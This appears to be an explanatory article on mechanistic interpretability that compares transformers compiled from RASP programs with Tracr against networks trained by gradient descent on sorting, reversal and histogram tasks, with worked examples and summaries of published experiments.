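# How compiled transformer programs differ from networks trained on the same tasks

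## Compiled programs, trained networks and the levels at which they can be compared

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as characters, words or numbers. Today's large language models use this architecture. A transformer's layers have a fixed form, but what they compute depends on a large set of numbers called weights. The weights almost always come from training, in which an optimisation procedure called gradient descent adjusts them little by little until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Nobody specifies how the trained network reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out its method from the weights and from the network's activity as it runs.

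For small, well-defined tasks, transformer weights can also be compiled from a program. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. They worked out how many layers a program needs but did not produce the weights. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that turns a RASP program into transformer weights without training. The result is a *compiled model*, whereas a *trained network* has weights found by gradient descent.

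Compiled and trained networks can perform the same task, such as sorting a list, reversing it, counting how often each token occurs in it (a histogram), or adding two numbers modulo a third, but they may not do it in the same way. Interpretability researchers often aim to explain a network as a composition of *primitives*, basic operations from a fixed library combined in a stated order. Such a primitive-composition explanation is true of a compiled model by construction, but for a trained network it is a hypothesis, which researchers can test against compiled models.

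### Attention, feed-forward layers and the residual stream

A transformer holds one vector for each position in its input. At the start, this vector encodes the token and its position in the sequence. Attention layers and feed-forward layers then alternate, each adding its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running vector is called the *residual stream*. It works as a memory because an early layer can store a result there for a much later layer to use.

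A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position without access to the others. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, sets every negative entry to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The intermediate values are called hidden units. With enough of them, the layer can approximate almost any function of the vector it receives.

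An attention layer contains one or more heads, which move information between positions. For each pair of positions, a head computes a score from the vector at the receiving position (the query) and the vector at the sending position (the key). The softmax function turns each query's scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The full table of weights is the head's *attention pattern*. The head then adds the weighted average of some part of the senders' vectors to the receiver's vector. The matrix W_QK determines the scores, and the matrix W_OV determines what the head copies and where in the residual stream it puts the copy.

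The attention weights for each query sum to 1, so a head computes a weighted average rather than a total, and it must attend to at least one position. Both constraints complicate even simple tasks such as counting.

### RASP and three programs

Every variable in RASP is either a sequence as long as the input or a square table relating positions to each other. Two sequences are built in. `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` numbers the positions from 0. Programs build all other variables using a few operations.

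An *elementwise map* applies a function at each position separately. It can add 1 to every index or compare two sequences position by position. It corresponds to a feed-forward layer.

`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a *selector*, a table of true and false values with a row for each query and a column for each key. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "key less than query", the top row is true only for key 0, the middle row for keys 0 and 1, and the bottom row for all three. A selector corresponds to an attention pattern. `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence of values and, for each row, averages the values in the selected columns. With this selector and the values 10, 20, 30, it returns 10, 15, 20. A row with only one selected column returns that column's value unchanged, and a row with none returns a default such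 as 0.

`selector_width` counts the true entries in each row of a selector. Weiss and colleagues derive it from `select` and `aggregate`, so it is not strictly a basic operation. Lindner and colleagues explain that Tracr still treats it as one because the most efficient way to count uses a special token at the start of the input, and RASP programs cannot refer to that token.

The condition inside `select` can involve only one pair of positions at a time, as an attention score does. The language also allows no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *ALTA* (2025), a later language and compiler, adds loops and compiles to Universal Transformers, a variant that can repeat its layers.

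The programs below follow the library that DeepMind (2022), Google's AI laboratory, published with Tracr, in RASP's lighter notation. Reversal takes four lines:

```
length    = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, true))
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", `length` is 3 at every position and `opp_index` is 2, 1, 0. Position 0 therefore reads from position 2, position 1 from itself, and position 2 from position 0, which gives "yeh". Almost all of the computation goes into finding the length. Once each position has its `opp_index`, a single attention head can move the tokens into reverse order.

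The histogram is shorter still:

```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist     = selector_width(same_tok)
```

Each position selects every position that holds the same token, itself included, and counts them. On "hello" the output is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

Sorting works by counting too:

```
smaller    = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
fetch      = select(target_pos, indices, ==)
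sort       = aggregate(fetch, tokens)
```

A token with no smaller tokens in the list belongs at position 0, a token with one smaller token at position 1, and so on. The program computes each token's destination this way, then fills each position with the token that belongs there.

This version sorts only lists of distinct tokens. Two equal tokens would be sent to the same position, leaving the next one empty. Weiss and colleagues break such ties by position, with a selector that is true if either one token is smaller than the other or the two are equal and one comes earlier. Tracr does not support this selector because a head adds its scores for the two conditions. A position that meets both conditions scores 2 and a position that meets only one scores 1, so after Tracr sharpens the scores, the first position gets all the weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that within their construction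 this obstacle is general, except for very restricted selectors. They handle ties by adding a small multiple of the index to each token before sorting, which makes all the keys distinct.

### How attention counts

Suppose a head gives the same high score to *n* matching positions and a far lower score to the rest. Softmax then gives each match a weight of 1/*n*. If every match has the value 1, the head outputs an average of 1 for any *n*, so the number of matches can't be recovered from the output.

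A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a fixed marker in front of every input, makes the count recoverable. If the head always attends to the marker as well as the *n* matches, with the same score for each, then *n* + 1 positions share the weight equally and the marker gets 1/(*n* + 1). If the value that the head copies is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else, the head's output *x* is the marker's weight. A feed-forward layer can then compute the count as *n* = 1/*x* − 1. With no matches, the marker gets all the weight, so *x* is 1 and the count is 0.

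In Tracr, the matches and the marker score 1, all other positions score 0, and the compiler multiplies every score by 100 before the softmax. A match then outweighs a non-match by a factor of *e* to the power of 100, so for practical purposes attention is split exactly equally among the matches and the marker. The reciprocals get closer together as counts rise. 1/2 and 1/3 are about 0.17 apart, while 1/101 and 1/102 are only about 0.0001 apart. This matters little for a compiler, because the maximum input length is fixed beforehand and each possible reciprocal can be assigned its own count in advance.

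Tracr also uses the marker in ordinary selectors, giving it a score of ½, above the non-matches and below the matches. The marker therefore receives the attention weight only when a row selects nothing. Without it, as DeepMind notes in the compiler's documentation, softmax would give a row that selects nothing the same weights as one that selects everything.

A transformer can count without a marker by using position 0 in its place. In Weiss and colleagues' construction, a second head checks whether the selector picked position 0, so that a later step can add it back to the count if it did. Their histogram therefore needs two heads without a marker and one with it.

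### The six steps of Tracr

There is usually no independent record of how a trained network works, so it is hard to tell whether an interpretability method has explained it correctly. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to produce compiled models, which do come with such a record. The sorting program, compiled for the tokens 1, 2 and 3 and a maximum length of three, shows how compilation works.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph. Each operation becomes a node, with `tokens` and `indices` as the sources and `sort` as the final node.
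2. It works out which values each variable can take. The set is always finite, because the vocabulary and the input length are. For `target_pos` the compiler lists 0, 1, 2 and 3, since a selector over three positions could in general pick all three. The value 3 never occurs here, as no token is smaller than itself, and the spare entry does no harm.
3. It translates each node by itself, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Elementwise maps become feed-forward blocks. Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head, in which the selector fixes W_QK and the aggregation fixes W_OV. `selector_width` becomes an attention head followed by a feed-forward block.
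4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every block comes after the ones it depends on. The procedure is a heuristic, based on the longest path from the input to each node, and sometimes uses more layers than necessary. Where a layer has nothing to do, it stays in place and adds nothing.
5. It builds the residual stream by laying the variables' spaces side by side. Each variable gets its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others, and keeps it through the entire network, even in layers that have no use for it.
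6. It writes out the matrices. Blocks that share a layer merge, W_QK and W_OV each split into the two smaller matrices that a standard implementation expects, and the result runs as an ordinary transformer, except that it lacks layer normalisation (a rescaling step that most transformers include).

Much of what is distinctive about compiled models comes from the encodings in steps 2 and 5. By default, Tracr uses a *one-hot encoding*. A variable with four possible values occupies four dimensions, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0 in the other three. Tracr can also use a *numerical encoding*, which stores the value as a magnitude along a single direction. This suits averages, such as the fraction of earlier tokens that are an "x". A one-hot variable can pass through a head only if the head attends to one position at a time, because the average of two different one-hot vectors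 is not the code for any value. Keys and queries in Tracr must be one-hot.

With one-hot keys and queries, W_QK is the selector's condition written out as a table. For "less than" on the tokens 1, 2 and 3, it has a 1 for each of the three true pairs (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) and a 0 for each of the other six. Only this table in the compiled weights encodes that 2 is between 1 and 3. If the tokens were relabelled at random and the table changed to match, the model would work just as well.

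The feed-forward layers are *lookup tables* in much the same sense. For a map with one input, each possible input value leads directly to the code for its output. For a map with two inputs, the code in uithub's copy of the Tracr repository creates one hidden unit for every pair of values. The unit receives 1 if the first input has the right value, 1 if the second does, and a constant −1. The total is positive only when both match, so exactly one unit switches on, and it writes the answer for that pair. The method works for any function whatever and is correspondingly wasteful. To subtract `indices` from `length` in the reversal program with a maximum length of five, it needs 6 × 5 = 30 hidden units. Addition modulo *p* would need *p*². (Maps on numerical variables are cheaper in dimensions: the first matrix sorts the input into buckets and the second assigns each bucket an output.)

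### Sorting 3, 1, 2

The sorting program above uses a strict "less than", while the listing in Lindner and colleagues' paper uses "less than or equal". With "less than or equal", each token also counts itself, which adds one to every destination. Which version is right depends on where the numbering of positions begins. In the repository, the indices start at 0, the marker's position has no index, and the library's sorting program uses the strict comparison. With "less than or equal", the destinations for 3, 1, 2 would be 3, 1, 2, so position 0 would receive nothing and the token 3 would be sent to position 3, which does not exist. The printed version would be correct if the marker occupied index 0, as it does in Weiss and colleagues' sorting experiments. Their program adds 1 to every destination when a marker is present.

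With the strict comparison, the compiled model goes through these values:

| Quantity | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tokens that `smaller` selects | 1 and 2 | none | 1 |
| Weight left on the marker | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| `target_pos`, from 1/*x* − 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| `target_pos` as a one-hot vector | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
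| Position that `fetch` selects | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `sort` | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first attention layer produces the marker's weights, and the first feed-forward layer turns them into destinations. Up to that point, each column describes its input token. In the second attention layer, each column represents a position in the output. Position 0 uses its own index as the query, which matches the key 0 at position 1, so it copies the token 1 from there. In the same way, position 1 copies the 2 from position 2, and position 2 copies the 3 from position 0. The second feed-forward layer does nothing.

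Under the compiler's rules, the residual stream for this computation needs sixteen dimensions: four for the tokens and the marker, three for the indices, one for the constant 1, one for the marker's weight, four for `target_pos` and three for the output. (The repository adds another for a padding token.) The input occupies eight of these dimensions throughout, even after the model no longer uses it.

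### Five levels of comparison

Suppose gradient descent has produced another network that also turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. It may resemble the compiled model closely or hardly at all, and the phrase "the same algorithm" is too vague to specify how similar they are. Two networks can agree or differ at five levels, and explaining a network as a composition of primitives means claiming something different at each level.

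| Level | Two networks agree if | What the explanation claims of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | they give the same answer for every input in a stated set | the composed primitives compute the network's function on that set |
| Attention patterns | their heads pair up, and paired heads put similar weights on the same positions for each input | each `select` corresponds to a head that spreads its weight evenly over the selected positions |
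| Algorithm | they compute the same intermediate variables from the same predecessors, and their outputs depend on those variables in the same way | the program's variables exist in the network, and changing one changes the output as the program prescribes |
| Encoding | they store each shared variable in the same form, up to a rotation | each variable has a stated form, such as one-hot, and each primitive operates on that form |
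| Weights | their matrices are equal, up to changes that alter no computation | the matrices that implement each primitive are those the compiler would write, up to such changes |

Agreement in outputs is the easiest to establish and the least informative, because every correct sorting method produces the same outputs, including methods that never compute a destination for any token. Agreement also depends on the stated set of inputs. A Tracr model has a maximum length built into its tables, and a trained network may fail on lists longer than any in its training data, so two networks that agree on short inputs can differ on long ones.

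Attention patterns are easy to plot, but they show only where a head gets information from, not what it copies or what the next layer does with it. For example, a program can count the positions chosen by the selector `smaller`, as the sorting program does, or use `aggregate` to average the tokens there, and the same pattern would serve both purposes. Patterns can also differ while the variable stays the same, as in the histogram computed with and without a marker. Agreement on attention patterns is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement on the variables, so this level does not fit neatly between outputs and algorithm.

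Most people who offer an explanation of this kind are describing the algorithm. For the sorting program, the claim is that the network counts how many tokens are smaller than each token and uses that count to determine where the token goes. Researchers can test this with an *interchange intervention*, which copies an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another. If a destination of 0 replaces a computed 2, the network should assign the token to the front of the list. Formal definitions of sameness differ on how strict such a test should be.

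The answer also depends on how finely the program divides the work. The two versions of the histogram run the same algorithm if `hist` is treated as a single variable, but different algorithms if it is broken into the fractions and corrections that each version uses to compute the count. An explanation can therefore hold at a coarse level and fail at a finer one, so the significance of a reported match depends on which variables the researchers checked.

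A RASP program doesn't specify how a network encodes its variables. For example, "count the smaller tokens" is a function on numbers, and a network could store the result in four dimensions or one. When Lindner and colleagues compressed the compiled sorting model, its `target_pos` variable seemed to change from a one-hot to a numerical encoding. A network could also use Fourier features, which represent a number by the sine and cosine of an angle proportional to it. If a network's encoding differs from the compiled model's, the program can still be a correct account of the variables, but the difference refutes more specific claims, such as that a certain feed-forward layer is a lookup table over one-hot inputs. Explanations that use Tracr's blocks as primitives make such claims, at least implicitly.

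Two models with equal weights also match at every other level, but unequal weights are only weak evidence of any other difference. Rotating the axes of a compiled model's residual stream, and adjusting its matrices to match, changes nearly all of its weights without changing its outputs. Factoring W_QK differently or renumbering the hidden units also changes weights without affecting outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect a trained network to reproduce a compiler's matrices. Lindner and colleagues themselves consider the alignment of Tracr's variables with the axes unrealistic.

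The library of primitives may also be too small. A RASP selector either picks a position or doesn't, and it gives equal weight to every position it picks, whereas a real attention head can spread its weight in any proportions. RASP also cannot express a component that makes one output a little more probable and another a little less, which is how circuits in language models often work. A trained network that matches no RASP program at the level of the algorithm might still match a program in some richer language. Failure to find a match is therefore evidence against explanations built from RASP's primitives, but weaker evidence against the general idea that a program can describe the network's algorithm.

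Superposition and redundancy make the comparison harder in practice. A network stores features in *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Reading one feature then picks up some interference from the others. Standard Tracr models avoid superposition by design. A network has *redundancy* when two or more of its components can each do the same job. *Ablation*, which means removing or replacing a component's output to see what the network loses, then shows little damage even if the component was doing that job.

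## Attention patterns of networks trained at the size the program predicts

The paper that introduced RASP contained the first side-by-side comparison of its programs with trained networks. Weiss and colleagues had no compiled weights, so they used their RASP interpreter instead. For any program, the interpreter computes how many layers and heads a transformer needs, and it can draw the positions that each selector picks on a given input. They trained ordinary transformers of exactly that size and compared the learned attention patterns with the drawings. The experiments therefore cover two of the five levels, outputs and attention patterns.

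The eight tasks included reversal, sorting, and the histogram with and without a BOS marker. In the double histogram task, the network counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. In another task, it lists the distinct tokens from most to least frequent. In Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, which use one and two kinds of bracket respectively, the network must decide at every position whether the brackets so far balance, could still balance, or can no longer balance.

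For each task, Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers, one for each combination of two learning rates and two rates of decay. Each trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 50,000 random sequences of up to 100 tokens. The alphabet had 100 symbols for reversal and sorting, and 26 for the histogram and frequency tasks. The table shows the best of the four accuracies. The verdicts in the last column come from *Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments.

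| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Best test accuracy | Do the attention patterns match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 | 1 | 99.99% | partly |
| Histogram with marker | 1 | 1 | 100% | yes |
| Histogram without marker | 1 | 2 | 99.97% | partly |
| Double histogram | 2 | 2 | 99.58% | partly |
| Sorting | 2 | 1 | 99.96% | no |
| Tokens by frequency | 3 | 2 | 95.99% | no |
| Dyck-1 | 2 | 1 | 99.67% | partly |
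| Dyck-2 | 3 | 1 | 99.85% | no |

The trained networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of the eight tasks, so the program's size was nearly always enough. Their attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, and on sorting they did not match at all, even though accuracy was 99.96%.

### Histograms and reversal

The trained network's attention fully matched the program's on the histogram task with a marker, where the program needs a single head. For each "a" in the input "§aabbaabb", where § is the marker, the program selects the marker and all four a's, so each of these five positions gets a weight of 1/5. The feed-forward layer then recovers the count as 1/(1/5) − 1 = 4. In the trained head, each letter also attended to the marker and to the letters of its own kind, although nothing in the training specified where the head should attend.

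The attention to the marker is better evidence than the attention to identical letters, which is unsurprising in a counting task. The marker contains no letter to count, and the program computes its answer from the marker's share of the attention weight. Many heads in BERT, an early language model, attend to separator tokens, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that counting may also be one role of those tokens.

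A network of this size could have used at least one other attention pattern, in which the head spreads its weight evenly over the whole input. Every position would then receive the fraction of a's, the fraction of b's and the marker's own share. Dividing the fraction of a's by the marker's share gives the number of a's. The feed-forward layer would have to do more computation, because it would need to pick out the right letter and combine two quantities, while the program's version inverts one. That may be why training settled on the program's pattern.

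On reversal, the trained network's attention matched the program's well in the second layer but poorly in the first. The program's first head averages over the whole input to find the length *n*, and its second head uses the length to make position *i* attend to position *n* − 1 − *i*. The heatmap for the input "abcde" shows the same pattern in the trained network's second head, and Weiss and colleagues call the match with the program's `flip` selector visually perfect. The network's first head, however, favours the last position, and they conclude that the network had learned another way of finding the length. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024) also cites reversal as only a partial match.

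Weiss and colleagues do not explain how attention to the last position would yield the length, but one simple possibility is that a head copies the last position's index, *n* − 1, to every position. On "abcde" this index is 4. The copied index is the number the second layer needs, and the head would supply it without computing any reciprocals. Such a head is easy to build with softmax, because the last position gets nearly all the weight if scores rise steeply with the index.

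RASP cannot express this head directly. A selector judges each pair of positions separately, and a pair contains no information about whether a later position exists. A RASP program that reads from the last position therefore has to compute the length first. Weiss and colleagues sketch an additional operation, `select_best`, which keeps only the highest-scoring position in each row. They introduce it to shorten the Dyck-2 program (the three-layer count in the table assumes it) and note that softmax gives real attention heads this ability. If the trained reversal network did copy the last index, it used an operation that RASP lacks to compute nearly the same variable as the program. The program would then describe the network correctly at a coarse level but be wrong about how its first layer works.

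### Removing a layer or a head

A RASP program proves only that a certain size is sufficient. To see whether smaller networks would also suffice, Weiss and colleagues repeated the training with one head fewer per layer, with one layer fewer, and with one layer fewer but twice as many heads. In the last case they also doubled the width, so that each head kept the same number of dimensions. The accuracies from these experiments are averages over runs, so they differ slightly from the best accuracies above.

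| Task | Program's size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.9% | – | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Histogram without marker | 99.9% | 91.9% | – | – |
| Double histogram | 99.0% | 73.5% | 40.5% | 83.5% |
| Sorting | 99.8% | – | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Tokens by frequency | 93.9% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| Dyck-1 | 99.3% | – | 96.9% | 96.4% |
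| Dyck-2 | 99.7% | – | 98.8% | 94.1% |

Accuracy on reversal dropped sharply when the network had one layer instead of two. In separate runs that Weiss and colleagues present in their slides, a one-layer network reached only 39.6% after 50 epochs, while a two-layer network reached 99.6% after 20. This fits the program well, because at the first layer a position's vector holds its own token and index but not the length of the input, so the head cannot yet direct that position's attention to the opposite end.

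A small network that succeeds proves that the program is larger than it needs to be, but a failure is weaker evidence because the network may only have trained badly. The drops on the bracket tasks are also small. Those tasks have only three possible answers at each position, so a network can score well with a partly correct strategy.

Zavoral and colleagues found that a one-layer network can learn even reversal if the strings vary little in length. They trained such networks to reverse strings of a's and b's whose lengths all fell within a range of ten, for example from 31 to 40. The networks were perfect or nearly perfect on new strings in that range but failed on longer and shorter ones. Networks trained to copy a string or to swap its a's and b's, by contrast, usually handled shorter inputs. Zavoral and colleagues suspect that the attention needed for reversal depends so heavily on length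 that a network cannot easily learn it from a restricted range.

Their result does not contradict the 23.1%. They used sequence-to-sequence transformers, which normally have an encoder for the input and a separate decoder for the output. One layer of each already performs several attention steps in a row. Their networks also had to handle only ten possible lengths, against about a hundred in the earlier experiments. But their result limits the prediction of two layers to reversal in general. A network can score almost perfectly on a test set without having learned that.

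Weiss and colleagues tested their networks on inputs from the same range of lengths as in training, so the 99.99% accuracy on reversal does not show how the network would perform beyond 100 tokens. *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* reports two-layer transformers that learned copying, reversal and forms of sorting, and that also handled sequences longer than any in training.

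### Sorting with one layer

Sorting was the only task on which a smaller network did as well as one of the program's size. One-layer networks averaged 99.0% accuracy with one head and 99.9% with two, the best result of all. A one-layer network lacks the RASP program's second attention layer, which moves the tokens to their destinations.

Weiss and colleagues plotted the attention of the one-layer networks and found it fairly uniform. They infer that the networks were in effect performing bucket sort, in which one head attends to every position to count how often each symbol occurs. Each position then computes its output from these counts, without further information from the other positions.

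Suppose the alphabet is a, b, c and the input is "cabca", with a marker in front. Uniform attention gives each of the six positions a weight of 1/6, so the head outputs 2/6 for a, 1/6 for b, 2/6 for c and 1/6 for the marker. Dividing by the marker's share gives counts of 2 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. Adding these in alphabetical order gives running totals of 2 for a, 3 for b and 5 for c. If the positions after the marker are numbered from 0, each position outputs the first symbol whose running total exceeds its number. Positions 0 and 1 output a, position 2 outputs b, and positions 3 and 4 output c.

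The RASP program reaches the same answer by another route, with ties broken by position:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | c | a | b | c | a |
| RASP: destination of this token | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| RASP: position it copies from | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Bucket sort: totals received | a 2, b 1, c 2 | a 2, b 1, c 2 | a 2, b 1, c 2 | a 2, b 1, c 2 | a 2, b 1, c 2 |
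| Output | a | a | b | c | c |

The bucket sort does not assign tokens to destinations or move them. The two a's in the output do not come from particular a's in the input, so ties need no special treatment. There is also no `target_pos` variable for an interchange intervention to act on. If the inference from the heatmaps is right, the program and the one-layer network produce the same outputs using different algorithms.

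The method needs a bounded alphabet because it keeps a separate total for every possible symbol. A residual stream of 256 dimensions had plenty of room for 100 symbols. With many more symbols than dimensions, the totals would begin to interfere with one another, and no fixed width would be enough for an unlimited alphabet. The feed-forward layer's weights must also encode the order of the whole alphabet. The RASP program compares tokens two at a time, so in principle it works for an alphabet of any size, though Weiss and colleagues add that a real transformer would need sufficiently stable embeddings. A Tracr model loses this advantage because its vocabulary is fixed when the program is compiled, yet it still compares tokens in pairs instead of keeping a total for each symbol.

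The shortcut also affects an argument by Weiss and colleagues about efficient transformers, which save computation by letting each position attend to only some of the others. Sorting *n* items by comparison takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, so they argue that a transformer that attends over fewer pairs of positions than that must lose expressive power. The argument assumes an unlimited alphabet. With a fixed set of symbols, sorting by counting takes on the order of *n* steps, and gradient descent appears to have produced such a solution.

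One-layer sorting can also work in other ways. In a 2023 project, Qi and Zhong studied one-layer, single-head, attention-only transformers that sort lists of small integers. These networks had no feed-forward layer in which to rebuild the order from the totals.

### Training with the program's attention patterns as targets

When a trained network does not match a program, the program may be too hard to learn, or training may lead to a different solution. Weiss and colleagues tested the first possibility on sorting, the double histogram and the frequency task. For each task, they trained a new network for 250 epochs to produce both the right outputs and the program's attention patterns. At each step they measured the mean squared difference between a head's attention weights and those of the corresponding selector, multiplied it by 100 because it was small, and added it to the usual training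 loss.

All three networks learned their tasks, reaching 99.9% accuracy on the double histogram, 99.9% on the frequency task and 99.0% on sorting. Their attention patterns came to resemble the program's, so gradient descent can find those patterns, at least when it is given attention targets. A two-layer network can hold them, so lack of capacity cannot explain why the sorting networks trained without attention targets learned different ones. Training without the targets must have favoured a different solution.

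Whether the program's solution is better once learned is less clear. On the frequency task, the best network without attention targets had reached only 95.99%, but it had also trained for less than half as long. On sorting, the attention targets brought no gain. The 99.0% is below the 99.96% of the best ordinary network, even though the alphabet was smaller, at 52 symbols. (These accuracies count individual tokens. If errors were independent, 99.0% would mean that a list of 50 tokens came out entirely correct about 60% of the time.)

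The targets also constrained only the attention patterns, and in the second and third layers of the frequency network they covered only one of the two heads. The variables of a network trained this way may therefore still differ from the program's.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Each task had only four training runs, all with different settings, so the runs cannot show whether training repeatedly arrives at one solution or at several. The evidence about attention is even weaker, because Weiss and colleagues judged the similarity by eye and set no threshold for a match. They could have measured how far an ordinary network's attention was from the program's with the same squared difference they used as a training target.

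Each heatmap also shows one network on one input. The plotting script in tech-srl's *rasp-exps* (2021), the published code for the experiments, takes one trained network and one sequence, such as "abcde". The printed examples have five tokens for reversal and nine for the histogram, while the training sequences had up to 100. A head that favours the last of five positions might behave differently in a sequence of eighty.

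The most serious gap is the lack of a causal test, which later work on extracting programs from trained networks includes. A simple test for reversal would be to run the network on "abcde" and "abcdefg", then replace the first head's output in the longer run with its output from the shorter one. If that output encodes the length, position 0 should now read from position 4 and return "e" instead of "g". This would happen whether the head had averaged over the whole input or copied the last index, so the test would show whether the network has the program's length variable even though its attention pattern is different.

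## Hand-built and learned solutions to the histogram task across network sizes

Weiss and colleagues trained each network at the size its program predicted or slightly below it, a range too narrow to show how a network's algorithm depends on its size. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) covered a much wider range for a single task, the histogram, in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*. They worked out by hand which weights solve the task exactly, then trained thousands of networks to see at which sizes gradient descent succeeds and how the trained networks solve the task. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Counting in Small Transformers* (2025).

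Each network has one layer with a single attention head. The alphabet has *T* symbols, each sequence has *L* tokens, each position's vector has *d* dimensions, and the feed-forward layer has *p* hidden units. The networks have no information about positions, since order does not affect a count. The head passes on the token vectors unchanged. The output layer scores every possible count, and the network outputs the count with the highest score.

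The networks differ in how the head weights the tokens. In a comparing network, the weights depend on how well two tokens' vectors match, as in ordinary attention. Some comparing networks also have a BOS marker in front of the input. In a fixed-mixing network, the weights are a learned table that stays the same for every input. Behrens and colleagues trained each kind with and without softmax. Without softmax, the weights need not sum to 1, so a head can output a total instead of an average.

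### Two ways to count the same letters

For the sequence A B D D B B over the alphabet A, B, C, D, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. In this example, *d* is 4 and each letter has a one-hot vector, so B is (0, 1, 0, 0).

A comparing network without softmax can weight each token by its dot product with the receiving token, which is 1 for the same letter and 0 for any other. At a B, the head adds up the three B's and returns (0, 3, 0, 0). Adding this to the position's own B, which is already in the residual stream, gives (0, 4, 0, 0). A single hidden unit can then add the four entries and subtract 1 to get the count, 3. The same unit works for every letter, because the attention has already given all other letters zero weight. Behrens and colleagues call this *relation-based counting*.

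A fixed-mixing network can give every position the same weight, 1/6. The head then outputs each letter's share of the sequence, (1/6, 3/6, 0, 2/6), at every position. At a B, the residual connection adds 1 to the B entry, giving (1/6, 3/2, 0, 2/6). The feed-forward layer has one hidden unit per letter, which subtracts 1 from that letter's entry and outputs 0 if the result is negative. Because a share cannot exceed 1, only the unit for the position's own letter stays active. Its value is 1/2, and multiplying by the sequence length gives 3, the number of Bs. Behrens and colleagues call this *inventory-based counting* because the network counts every letter in the alphabet and then selects one count.

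| | At A | At B | At D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation-based: vector after attention | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |
| Sum of entries, minus 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Inventory-based: vector after attention | (7/6, 1/2, 0, 1/3) | (1/6, 3/2, 0, 1/3) | (1/6, 1/2, 0, 4/3) |
| Values of the four hidden units | (1/6, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1/2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1/3) |
| Sum of hidden units, times 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

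The RASP histogram is relation-based because its selector compares tokens in pairs and `selector_width` counts the matches without reference to the alphabet. The network that Weiss and colleagues trained with a marker showed the same attention pattern. The one-layer sorting networks instead worked from an inventory, apparently tallying every symbol under near-uniform attention.

### How many hidden units each kind of attention needs

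Behrens and colleagues give exact weights for all six kinds of network when *d* is at least *T*. The token vectors can then all be orthogonal, as in the example. A Tracr model always meets this condition because it reserves one dimension for each symbol.

| Attention | Strategy | Hidden units that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing, without softmax | relation-based | 1 |
| Comparing with a marker, without softmax | relation-based | 1 |
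| Comparing with a marker and softmax | relation-based | 1 |
| Comparing with softmax, no marker | inventory-based | *T* |
| Fixed mixing, without softmax | inventory-based | *T* |
| Fixed mixing with softmax | inventory-based | *T* |

Ordinary softmax attention without a marker can compare tokens, yet its construction needs as many hidden units as fixed mixing does. Softmax weights sum to 1, so in the example the entries of the head's output do too, and adding the position's own token brings the total to 2 whatever the count. A hidden unit that sums the entries therefore can't distinguish one count from another. The entry for the position's own letter still depends on the count, provided that the head leaves some weight on the other letters, but the feed-forward layer needs a separate detector for each letter to read the count from that entry.

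A marker solves this problem without needing a dimension of its own. Its vector can be (1, 1, 1, 1), the sum of the four letter vectors, so that it matches every letter equally well. With sharp softmax attention, a B splits its weight evenly among three B's and the marker. The vector after attention is (1/4, 2, 1/4, 1/4), and its entries sum to 2.75. The sum is 3 at a D and 3.5 at the A. Because the sum now depends only on the count, one hidden unit is again enough.

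Weiss and colleagues predicted that a single head would need a marker for this task, and Behrens and colleagues present their other constructions as evidence that it does not, but the two claims apply to different tasks. In the networks of Behrens and colleagues, *L* is fixed, so a share of 3/10 always means a count of 3. When the length varies, the same share can mean different counts. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that if a sequence is written out twice in a row, every count doubles but all the averages stay the same. A softmax layer without position information therefore gives the same output for both sequences and must be wrong on at least one. The RASP program has to work at every length, and its marker (or the second head that replaces it) lets it tell such sequences apart.

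### From attention weight to answer

After softmax, the count *n* is encoded in a reciprocal such as 1/(*n* + 1), but the networks of Behrens and colleagues need only one hidden unit because they choose among a finite list of counts and so don't have to invert the reciprocal. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer that outputs the count as a number needs a number of hidden units proportional to the length of the longest sequence, because it must approximate 1/*x* closely enough to separate neighbouring counts.

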